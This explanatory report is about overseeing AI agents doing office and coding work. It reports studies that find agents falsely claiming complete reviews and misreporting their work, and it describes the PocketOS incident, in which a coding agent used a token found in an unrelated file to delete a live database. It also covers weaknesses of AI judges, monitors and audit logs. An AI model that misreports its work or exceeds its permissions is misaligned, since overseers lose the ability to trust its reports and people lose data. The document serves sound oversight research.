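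These cases don't show how common invented sources are, since they include only reports that someone checked. They do suggest that errors are more likely to remain in internal documents. KPMG's report was public, so the organisations it described could read it and object. If an agent invents a case study in a memo that only three managers read, the company it describes will never see it.

### Checking a finished document

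The manager has several ways to check the spending report, and they find different errors.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with an earlier version | Changed figures, changed wording, deletions | Errors that were already there; everything in a newly written document | Low for small edits, high after a reorganisation |
| Trace figures and claims to their sources | The packaging figure, the misread contract, invented citations | The courier's invoice | Several minutes for each item |
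| Recompute from the ledger | The packaging figure, the courier's invoice, the wrong total | The misread contract; errors in the ledger | Low if the records are in order |
| Ask a second reader who knows the subject | Missing topics, implausible claims, weak conclusions | Plausible but wrong figures | A colleague's time |

Comparing versions works best when the agent has made a few small changes. Software can mark all of them in seconds, including a deletion that no reader would notice. If the agent has moved sections around, the software may mark most of the document as changed. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.2 had particular difficulty splitting and merging documents, so the comparison is likely to be hardest to read where the manager most needs it. A simpler test after a reorganisation is to compare the number of entries and the sum of the amounts before and after. This would catch a lost invoice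 or a changed figure, but not if the agent had swapped two suppliers' names.

The manager also needs to compare the right versions, because a colleague may have edited the document while the agent was working. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a system that ties an agent's edit to the version it started from and to an exact preview of the result. Its tests also included Git, which programmers use to track and combine versions of files. Git sometimes merged changes without reporting a conflict between edits, even though the changes included planted faults, such as edits that the agent had no authority to make. A merge without conflicts therefore doesn't show that the edits were right.

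The most direct way to check citations is to trace them to their sources. At two minutes each, someone could take an hour and a half to find out whether KPMG's 45 sources existed. Reading enough of each source to see whether it supported the claim might take ten minutes, or seven and a half hours for all 45. A full working day is little time to spend on a report carrying the firm's name. The quicker check would catch invented studies but miss the spending report's mistake about the contract, because the contract exists. An agent can make tracing faster by linking each claim to a page, but someone still has to open the link. The agent's assurance that it has checked everything can't replace this, because it may be false too.

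Tracing also starts from what the report includes, so it can't lead the manager to the courier's invoice, which the report leaves out. To find omissions, the manager has to start from the ledger and look for each large payment in the report. The manager also has to recompute the total from the ledger, because adding up the report's own table would only confirm the wrong total.

A second reader is most useful when they know something that isn't in the document. A warehouse manager might ask why a table shows no courier costs this month, when another accountant might notice nothing wrong. An AI model is a much cheaper second reader, at about half a cent per comparison in the DELEGATE-52 study, where GPT-5.4 judged whether original and returned documents were equivalent. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the study's specialised scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.47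 when the two documents were of similar length. AI judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. Newer models may be better at this, but the documents they judge will probably also contain fewer obvious mistakes.

For the spending report, the manager should probably recompute the totals from the ledger first, since that would quickly catch two of the three errors. The contract is worth checking before anyone agrees to a price rise. If the agent writes the same report every month, the company can automate the comparison with the ledger, leaving the manager more time for claims that need judgement.

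## How agents describe their own work

The finance agent sends the manager a work report along with the spending report. Suppose the agent writes that it read all 240 supplier emails from the quarter, matched every invoice to a purchase order and found no duplicates. The manager will use these claims to decide what still needs checking. If the agent opened only 90 of the emails, the manager will probably skip the one check that could have found a duplicate.

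Most people who delegate work to an agent read little besides its report, because reading everything the agent wrote would usually take too long. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that programmers often give an agent a task, turn to something else, and then rely on its report as their main account of what it changed and established. Other agents depend on these reports too. An agent that resumes a long job in a new session works from notes left in the previous session, so a false statement can affect later work before any person has read it.

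### What counts as an overclaim

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, identify overclaims only by comparing an agent's report with its transcript, so they don't have to guess the agent's intent. Suppose an agent reports that it read 240 emails and found no duplicate invoices, but its transcript shows that it opened only 90. The claim to have read 240 is an overclaim, whether it came from a miscount or from something more like a lie, and even if there really are no duplicate invoices. An agent that opened 90 emails and reported 90 has not overclaimed, even if it did a poor job.

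The evidence against an overclaim is already in the transcript, and the model had it available when it wrote its report. By contrast, someone has to look outside the document to expose an invented source, like those in KPMG's report.

### A test with unopened files

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a test in which agents review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. In its five tasks, agents plan a software team's next round of work from 519 documents, vet 240 mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files) and decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a backup job that fails but reports success.

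Nothing in the tasks is broken or impossible. Even the largest folder is only 76% of the text that the most limited of the commercial models can hold at once. The instructions don't pressure the agent to look successful, and they ask it to describe how it scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Software searched each transcript to identify the files the agent had "touched". A file counted as touched if a tool call had shown the agent, or a subagent working for it, at least one line that appears in no other file, even if the file had hundreds of lines. Seeing only the file's name did not count. The model Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, kept silent about it or falsely claimed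 a complete review.

In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that 52.8% were complete and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues classify both groups as misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The agent admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6%.

These are the results for seven of the models, with 100 runs each:

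| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Silent about the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
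| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Opus 5's reports always addressed a gap, either honestly or with a plainly false claim. Grok-4.6's reports seldom contained a false claim but usually omitted the gap, so a check for false statements alone would have passed most of its misleading reports.

In this test, an agent's claim to have read everything was very weak evidence that it had. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all 366 of those runs, such claims would have been false slightly more often than true.

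Some agents reported reading more files than they had opened. In one proof review, Sonnet 5 opened a single file and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Opus 5 reported reading all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had opened 175, and one of the other 46 contained the only planted defect it missed. A smaller GPT-5.6 model, GPT-5.6-terra, stated truthfully that it had compiled all 221, which means converting them into a form a computer can run. Compiling files doesn't show the agent their contents, and it had not opened 85 of them. One of the most useful reports also came from Opus 5, which said it had read 74 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

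### How much the test proves

The 67.9% figure is not a failure rate, because a sensible person wouldn't necessarily read 519 documents to plan a few weeks of work, and an agent may also do better to search for the relevant ones. The figure for silence is debatable too. In one security report, GPT-5.6-terra listed the areas it had covered and never claimed to have read everything, but it didn't mention 25 unopened files. Some readers would find that acceptable, although the agent had been asked to describe its scope. The false claims are harder to excuse, because an agent that chose to read selectively could have said so.

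The researchers made the folders large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler folders didn't reliably lead agents to overclaim. The results therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and the rates may not hold for small tasks such as sorting ten invoices. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the test against it, though Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate.

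Using a model as the judge seems to have introduced little random error. When the researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs, and most of the differences between its verdicts were over whether a report was silent or false. But the judge could still be consistently wrong, and it is an Anthropic model grading both Anthropic's agents and those of its competitors. Newer versions have since replaced most of the commercial models tested, so the table is a poor guide to which product to buy now.

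### Missed defects

Agents that touched every file still missed 32.4% of the planted defects in their folders. Those that did not mention a gap in their review missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%.

Agents missed defects mainly because they skipped files, not because they falsely claimed to have checked them. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The false claim makes things worse by giving the reader a reason not to look in the skipped files. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. An honest report therefore doesn't indicate a better review, but the manager can see from it which part of the work remains.

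In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which do part of the job for the main agent. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.7% without subagents.

The manager would still be better off with subagents. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. The remaining misleading reports may be harder to catch, because the main agent may never have seen the files itself. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

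### What programmers noticed

OverclaimBench measures agents on tasks that researchers designed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real programming sessions from 1,639 projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find and classify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes, making this the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%).

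In one session, a developer did what a careful manager might do and asked the agent to go through a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent only gave another assurance, saying that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer tried the feature, it immediately produced an error because the database lacked a column it needed.

Most episodes required extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust, but didn't damage any system. Among problems that the log showed being resolved, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 2.99% of cases and after the developer objected in 91.49%. These percentages probably understate how often agents correct themselves, because the study counts only problems that a developer raised and leaves out mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained.

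Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent per message from the developer, but misreporting made up a growing share of those that remained. The increase in its share wasn't statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately. Command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, have more misreporting and became more common, which may explain part of the increase.

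### What the records showed

Developers can object only to false claims that they notice. Yang and colleagues therefore checked 435 reports, each from a different session, against the agents' records, whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. "Unfaithful" is a broader term than "overclaim" because it includes statements that go beyond what the records support without contradicting them.

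By comparison, Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 3,600 episodes of misreporting in 20,574 sessions, so developers objected to such claims in at most 18% of sessions. The gap suggests that developers left many false claims unchallenged, though the broader definition must explain some of it. Yang and colleagues also took their reports from one of the two collections Tang and colleagues used, so the studies share data.

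To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues categorised 339 claims. A user had challenged each one, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported a change as done, but had sent it to the wrong copy of the project |
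| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new version was running and healthy, but the health check was of the old one |

The agents had usually done real work. The 225 tests passed, and a manager who checked that detail would have trusted the report more, even though its main claim was wrong. An office agent could make the same mistake if it filled in a payment form correctly and then reported that it had paid the supplier, when the payment still needed a second signature.

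The 69.3% figure probably overstates how common this category is among all false claims, because users soon notice when a feature an agent called finished doesn't work, but they may never count the items on a list.

Sorting out a case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes. A few long cases raise those averages, and the medians are three messages and 5.57 minutes. The times cover only the agent's recorded responses and actions, not the minutes a person spent reading, thinking and typing, so the full time is longer. The figures also leave out cases that nobody noticed, which may do the most damage.

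### A detector for false claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the transcript. The model works from their categories and must give evidence for each verdict. They tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports and compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. With the simple request, the model caught 59.7% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. So how a company sets up such a check can matter a great deal, even with the same model.

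About one claim in five was unfaithful in this test, and 91% of FaithDetector's alarms were correct. Where unfaithful claims are rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false. If only 5% of claims were unfaithful, and the detector still caught the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of faithful claims, about a third of its alarms would be false. Those rates might also differ in office work, since Yang and colleagues tested only public programming projects. They also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

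FaithDetector raised some false alarms because it was too strict. In one case, a standard installation command that normally creates a certain file had succeeded. The agent reported that the file existed, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked. A finance team might find that much caution tiresome for a saved spreadsheet but reasonable for a payment.

### Customer service and personal errands

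Outside programming, Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", where an agent tells a customer that a task is complete but the company's database shows otherwise. For example, an agent might announce a $686 refund that doesn't exist.

When agents in simulated customer service failed a task, they claimed success 45% of the time for an airline and 47% for a shop. Because they completed most tasks, these false claims occurred in about one conversation in ten. In telecoms support, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer there could also check the state of the device, and so didn't rely only on the agent to learn the result. That might explain the difference, but Advani cautions that one such setting is not enough to establish the cause.

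In a separate test with email, calendars, payments and other personal apps, agents recorded success on 75.8% of the failed tasks for which they gave a verdict. The tasks are closer to office work than anything in OverclaimBench, but the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are several generations old. The figure also excludes agents that always recorded success.

Advani found that AI judges were bad at detecting false claims of success, largely because confident closing language misled them. The judges were also older models and mostly assessed the conversation as a whole, while FaithDetector checks one claim at a time.

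### Why agents overclaim

The usual explanation for agents overstating their work is how they are trained. Developers let a model attempt many tasks, have a person or another model grade the attempts, and adjust the model to make highly graded behaviour more likely. A grader that reads only the final report, or can't easily check the work, may give a higher grade to a confident claim of completeness than to an honest account of a gap. On a short task this does little harm, because doing the work is the easiest way to have something to report. When the task covers 519 documents, doing all the work takes far more effort than claiming to have done it.

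Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". Its author thinks the models have picked up habits that made their work look good in training, and doesn't think they are pursuing a hidden plan. The author presents this as speculation, based mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks.

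Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility. The training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would have appeared only when people gave the model longer jobs. If so, developers would need both better graders and training tasks long enough that the model sometimes falls short.

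Some indirect evidence supports blaming the graders. OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, an earlier model, to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate how software responds to an agent. It learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making its simulations more accurate.

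In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This counts against the explanation that agents merely lose track of a few files, since false claims would then be concentrated among nearly complete reviews. The problem also does not seem to disappear as models become more capable. In the experiment with subagents, the stronger models in each family were about as likely as the weaker ones to mislead when a review was incomplete.

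None of these studies tests the explanation directly. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model with graders that differ only in whether they compare the report with the transcript. OpenAI came closest when it tried to fix o3 by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps the training taught them to admit when a task was impossible, but not when they had stopped halfway through a task that could be done.

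Some false statements probably have other causes. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a faulty step, it sometimes restated the step correctly and then certified that it had checked every line. The model may have recalled the familiar argument instead of examining the one in the file. A finance agent could similarly report the usual 30-day payment terms for a contract that allows only 14 days, even though its transcript would show that it had opened the contract.

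The essay's author saw about a 70% chance that such behaviour would be greatly reduced by April 2027, but was less sure that agents would stop overselling their work. Five months later, Smyth and colleagues' results from newer models didn't suggest that the problem was close to solved, though the tasks were different.

### Claims that software can check

Software can check some claims in a work report against the transcript, if the company has kept it. For other claims, the transcript contains only some of the evidence needed, or none.

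| Claim by the finance agent | What the transcript can settle | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all 240 emails" | Whether text from each email reached the agent | Whether the agent took in what it read |
| "I scheduled 198 payments" | How many payment calls the agent made, and the bank's replies | Whether the payments went through, which the bank's log shows |
| "The totals match the ledger" | Whether the agent ran a comparison, on which version, and the full result | Whether the ledger is right |
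| "I matched every invoice to a purchase order" | Whether the agent opened both documents | Whether it compared them properly |
| "There are no duplicate invoices" | Whether the agent searched, and where | Whether a better search would find one |
| "Costs rose because of courier prices" | Which figures the agent looked at | Whether that was the cause |
| "The report is complete" | Whether the agent carried out each listed step | Whether the list covered what the manager wanted |

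A transcript is more useful for refuting an agent's claims than for confirming them. One unopened email disproves an agent's claim to have read all 240 emails, but opening them all doesn't show that the agent read them carefully. In OverclaimBench, agents that had accessed every file sometimes saw less than half of the lines. Software that checks the claim also needs a list of the emails from a source other than the agent, ideally the mail server. If it took the list from the agent's report, it would miss any email the agent had overlooked.

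The manager could also ask the agent whether it did everything. The Redwood Research essay reports, from its author's experience, that agents usually admit straight away that they didn't, so the question is worth the few seconds it takes. But a "yes" is little evidence that the work is complete, as the case of the developer with the missing database column shows.

Agents could make checking easier by writing narrower reports. Yang and colleagues propose that each claim of success should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. The finance agent might then write that it had opened 90 of 240 emails, found no repeated invoice numbers in them and left 150 unopened. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether people who receive such reports check the right things, but the manager would at least know which emails to open.

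## Records of what agents did, and who can see them

When the finance agent reports that it opened 90 of 240 emails, the manager can check the number only if software kept a record while the agent worked. A system is *auditable* if authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did and verify the result, during the work or afterwards. Many companies that use agents already have part of such a record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the common tools for tracing agents capture prompts and tool calls for debugging and monitoring. Developers mostly want to know why the software went wrong, but someone investigating a payment also needs to know who authorised it and which rules applied that day.

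### What to record about one payment

Suppose the finance agent schedules a €4,200 payment to the packaging supplier on 9 November. A useful log entry would look roughly like this:

| Field | Example entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Task and who gave it | "Pay supplier invoices", set up by the finance manager on 2 March | Identifies whose instruction the agent was carrying out |
| Agent and harness | Finance agent 3.1, with the version of the software around it | An update to either can change behaviour |
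| Model | The model the company requested and the one that ran | The two can differ |
| Tool | Schedule payment | Identifies the kind of action |
| Arguments | €4,200, account ending 7731, invoice 2291 | Separates a correct payment from a wrong one |
| Result | The bank accepted it and returned a reference number | Separates an attempt from a completed action |
| Time | 10:14:32 | Puts approvals and actions in order |
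| Permission | Up to €5,000 without asking, version 6 of the rules | Records what the agent could do at that moment |
| Approver | None | Shows whether anyone approved this payment |
| Links | The supplier's email and the session in which an agent read it | Leads back to the source of the account number |

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a standard format that covers most of these fields. It has a log for each session and a signed statement that connects the sessions to their outcome, such as a change to a program or a resolved support case. For the finance agent, the outcome might be a paid invoice. Without that connection, an investigator who starts from the invoice has to search every session to find the ones that handled it. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, don't report any results from using the format.

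The format requires the statement to name an accountable owner, but a human reviewer is optional. In the customer service example, an agent resolves a case alone, and the statement gives a shared team address as the owner and omits the reviewer field. An investigator would know which department to contact but not whether anyone there had looked at the case.

A log that lists only the tools an agent used, without the arguments passed to them, would show 198 payments as 198 identical lines. The arguments are easy to leave out because logs without them are shorter and expose less information. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds this gap in a draft internet standard for authorising agents, whose minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

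### When an approval counts

Zhao uses an invented case to show why the approver field needs care. In it, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March and requires each one to have a permission, approved beforehand, that names the recipient and the file. The relevant records are the agent's own log, an authorisation server's record of permissions, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries.

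For one email, all three records agree. A user approved the permission at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered the file named in the permission to the recipient named there. Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. The server's log for the hour of a third email was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether that email broke the rule.

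The firm would need a match for every delivery to prove its claim, because a single exception would disprove it. Many companies probably couldn't prove a similar claim today, even if it were true, because they have no second system that records approvals.

Similarly, a click on "yes" in a chat window is weak evidence because the agent's own software records it. The manager's approval is stronger evidence if it names the amount and the account and a separate system stores it. If it says only "pay the packaging supplier", the agent could send the money to a different account and the approval would still seem to cover it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes mismatches between what a person approved and what the agent did among the problems that records need to expose.

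### How a log reveals tampering

A log is less useful if someone can quietly edit it after a mistake. The usual protection is to chain the entries together, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) does as follows:

1. The software writes the first entry and calculates a *digest* from it and a fixed starting value. A digest is a short string of characters that changes completely if even one character of the text changes.
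2. It writes the second entry and stores the first digest with it. It then calculates a new digest from both.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each one carries the digest of the one before.
4. To check the log, a program recalculates all the digests from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

Suppose someone changes €4,200 to €2,400 in entry 57. The digest of that entry would no longer match the copy stored in entry 58. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate entry 57 and everything after it. Anyone with full control of the log could do that, because calculating an ordinary digest requires no secret. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends storing a copy of the latest digest outside the system. The company could email it to its accountants every evening. They would learn nothing about the payments, but the company could no longer rewrite that day's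 log without creating a mismatch with the emailed copy.

Another option is to calculate the digests with a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that software detected all 500 attempts to tamper with such a log by changing a field, removing or swapping entries, or forging digests. This follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed. The logs had only ten entries each, and the test covered only attackers without the key. An employee who runs the logging system might well have it. The test also didn't include cutting off the end of a log. The remaining entries would still form a valid chain, so the company would need an outside copy of the latest digest to notice.

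Chaining log entries protects only what the software recorded. It preserves false entries as well as true ones, and a payment that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about signatures, which show who produced a record but not whether it is complete or true.

To find missing entries, the company has to compare the log with one that the agent's software didn't write. *Hearsay* (2026) tests a way to do this for the harness. A separate process stores every request the harness sends to the model and every reply, and a program compares this ledger with the harness's own record. If something appears only in the ledger, the harness left it out, while anything that appears only in the harness's record was invented or rewritten.

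The comparison has to be automatic, because giving examiners the ledger didn't help them answer questions about a run. They mostly cited the agent's own words from it. The ledger proves that the agent produced those words, but they may still be false. A company that collects more logs without tools for comparing them may gain little.

### Investigating the payment

Three weeks after the payment, the packaging supplier complains that it never received the €4,200. An investigator opens the log and finds that at 10:12 the agent read an email with an invoice and new bank details. At 10:13 it changed the account in the supplier file, and at 10:14 it scheduled the payment.

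With these entries and the bank's log, the investigator can tell where the money went and which email the account number came from. The log has no record of the phone call that the company requires when bank details change. The missing record is good evidence that nobody made the call, but only if staff always record such calls.

If the log includes the agent's instructions, the investigator can also check whether they contained the rule about phone calls. If the rule was missing, the company needs to add it. If the agent had the rule and ignored it, the payment software should block payments to new accounts until someone confirms that the call was made.

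Finding out why the agent ignored a rule is much harder. The transcript may include the model's written reasoning, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a model may act on a different strategy from the one its reasoning suggests. They still consider reasoning one of the best available sources on why an agent acted as it did.

Other facts were never in the company's systems. If a thief had taken over the supplier's real mailbox, the email would look genuine in every log. If the manager had approved the payment, the record would show when they did so, but not whether they noticed the new account number.

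### The PocketOS deletion

A record helps little if people read it too late, as a well-documented failure from programming shows. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the database. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*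 that the resulting outage lasted more than 30 hours.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". Crane presents this "confession" as the agent admitting its failure on the record, but it is better to treat it as another work report, written after the event. The transcript could confirm some of it, such as the agent's statement that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. But the agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment, which may or may not be the real reason.

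Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the incident. The command carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any command from a person or an automated script. A log of such requests would have identified the token but not necessarily the agent using it.

The token's permissions were the most useful warning available before the deletion. Crane had created it to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, someone reviewing each token's permissions might have noticed the problem weeks earlier.

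Nobody could have read a log and stepped in within nine seconds. Railway has since made every deletion reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were. An alert about a deleted database would now reach someone in time to reverse the deletion. The finance department could similarly hold the first payment to any new account until the next day.

Crane spent the Saturday helping PocketOS's customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails that other companies held. On the Monday he confirmed that the missing data had been recovered.

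### Several agents, several companies

The finance agent may be several agents, with one reading the mailbox, another maintaining the supplier file, and another scheduling payments. The payment agent receives an account number but not the email it came from, so its log can be complete and still contain nothing suspicious.

In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe several ways investigators can fail to find the cause of a problem in such a system. The records may have gaps, or they may be complete but too long for anyone to find the decisive step. Better records help with both problems. Sometimes, though, there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

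They also describe a case from mid-2025 in which four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and they spent four days searching for the contents, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. A log showing only that the file existed would have reinforced their mistake. They needed a record of who had created it and from what source. An office has the same problem when an agent adds an account number to a supplier file and other agents then treat the file as authoritative.

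Companies can reduce these problems by having agents pass work to each other in fixed forms instead of free text. A payment request form could have a field for the source of the bank details, and the software could reject any request that left it empty. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging how each agent interpreted what it received, which would help an investigator find where a misunderstanding began.

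If the agents and two bookkeepers share a login, the bank's log can't show which of them made a payment that is missing from the agents' logs. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own identity, linked to a named person who is responsible for that agent.

The difficulties grow when the packaging supplier has an agent too. The buyer's log might show that the supplier's agent confirmed the new account, while the supplier's log shows only a question about an invoice. Each company can read its own log, but the two logs may share no reference number for matching their entries. Reid and colleagues propose a shared way of identifying agents and a log in which each company signs the part about its own agents. A signature makes later changes to a record detectable, which matters when the two companies disagree, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

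Timing can also mislead an investigator. In one example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the log recorded only the limit the agent was working with, the purchase would look authorised. The entry should also include when the agent last checked the limit.

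Reid and colleagues propose a framework and don't test these measures, but they suggest a way for companies to test their own records. Someone picks a few finished jobs and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened and where a person could have stepped in. If a reviewer needs two hours to find out where one account number came from, the company probably can't trace a hundred.

### Who can see what

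The people with an interest in the payment have access to very different parts of the record. The details depend on the product and the contracts, but this is a typical arrangement:

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The user (the finance manager) | The conversation, the work report, approval requests and any activity history the product displays | Records in systems they have no access to; how other people's agents contributed |
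| The deployer (the company) | Its own systems' logs, permissions and approvals; transcripts, if it stored them or the product lets it export them | What happens inside the provider's systems; the supplier's records |
| The provider (the model's developer) | Text sent to the model, its replies and the tool calls it requested, across many customers | Whether a payment went through; checks that people make afterwards; often, which calls belong to the same job |
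| An affected outsider (the supplier) | The emails and payments that reach it | The agent's log, its instructions, who approved the payment, and perhaps that an agent was involved at all |

The bank has the best evidence of where the money went, but it doesn't know what the manager wanted. The supplier is the first to know that the money didn't arrive, but it can see almost nothing else. The company could make complaints easier to investigate by putting a reference number in every payment notice. The supplier could quote the number when it complains, and staff could use it to find the right log entry without showing the supplier anything confidential.

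Deployers usually have the most complete view of what agents did, but only if they decide in advance to keep the records. In Kainan and Hershman's format, a customer service statement may leave out a session log that contains another company's product secrets. The deployer would then have a signed summary of the case without the evidence that supports it.

### What a provider can count

Providers serve thousands of companies, so they can produce statistics that no single deployer could. The main example is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies connect their software to Claude, and had Claude classify each call from its context.

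About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

These figures are reassuring on average, but 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. The share depends heavily on what people use agents for. A programmer can usually undo a file edit, but an office agent that writes to customers takes an irreversible action with every message. The share could rise as agents spread from programming to sales and finance, even if they were no less careful.

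A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, where involvement might matter more. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks grow, and that experienced users, who may bring more of the complex tasks, give agents more freedom. In its coding product, experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

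Of the study's limits that Anthropic acknowledges, the most important for oversight is that it could analyse only single API calls, because it has no reliable way to join them into sessions. Reading an email, updating a supplier's account and scheduling a €4,200 payment can each look routine but be dangerous in sequence. The company running the agent could see that sequence, but Anthropic couldn't see it in this study.

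The labels also came from a model, Claude. When Anthropic checked samples by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none, as it might when an agent analyses a customer's message unsupervised. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But the estimates could also miss some human involvement. If a company's accountant reviews every payment in a separate system before it goes out, Anthropic would never see that review. The 73% figure is best read as the most human involvement Anthropic could detect from the calls, and more checking may take place elsewhere.

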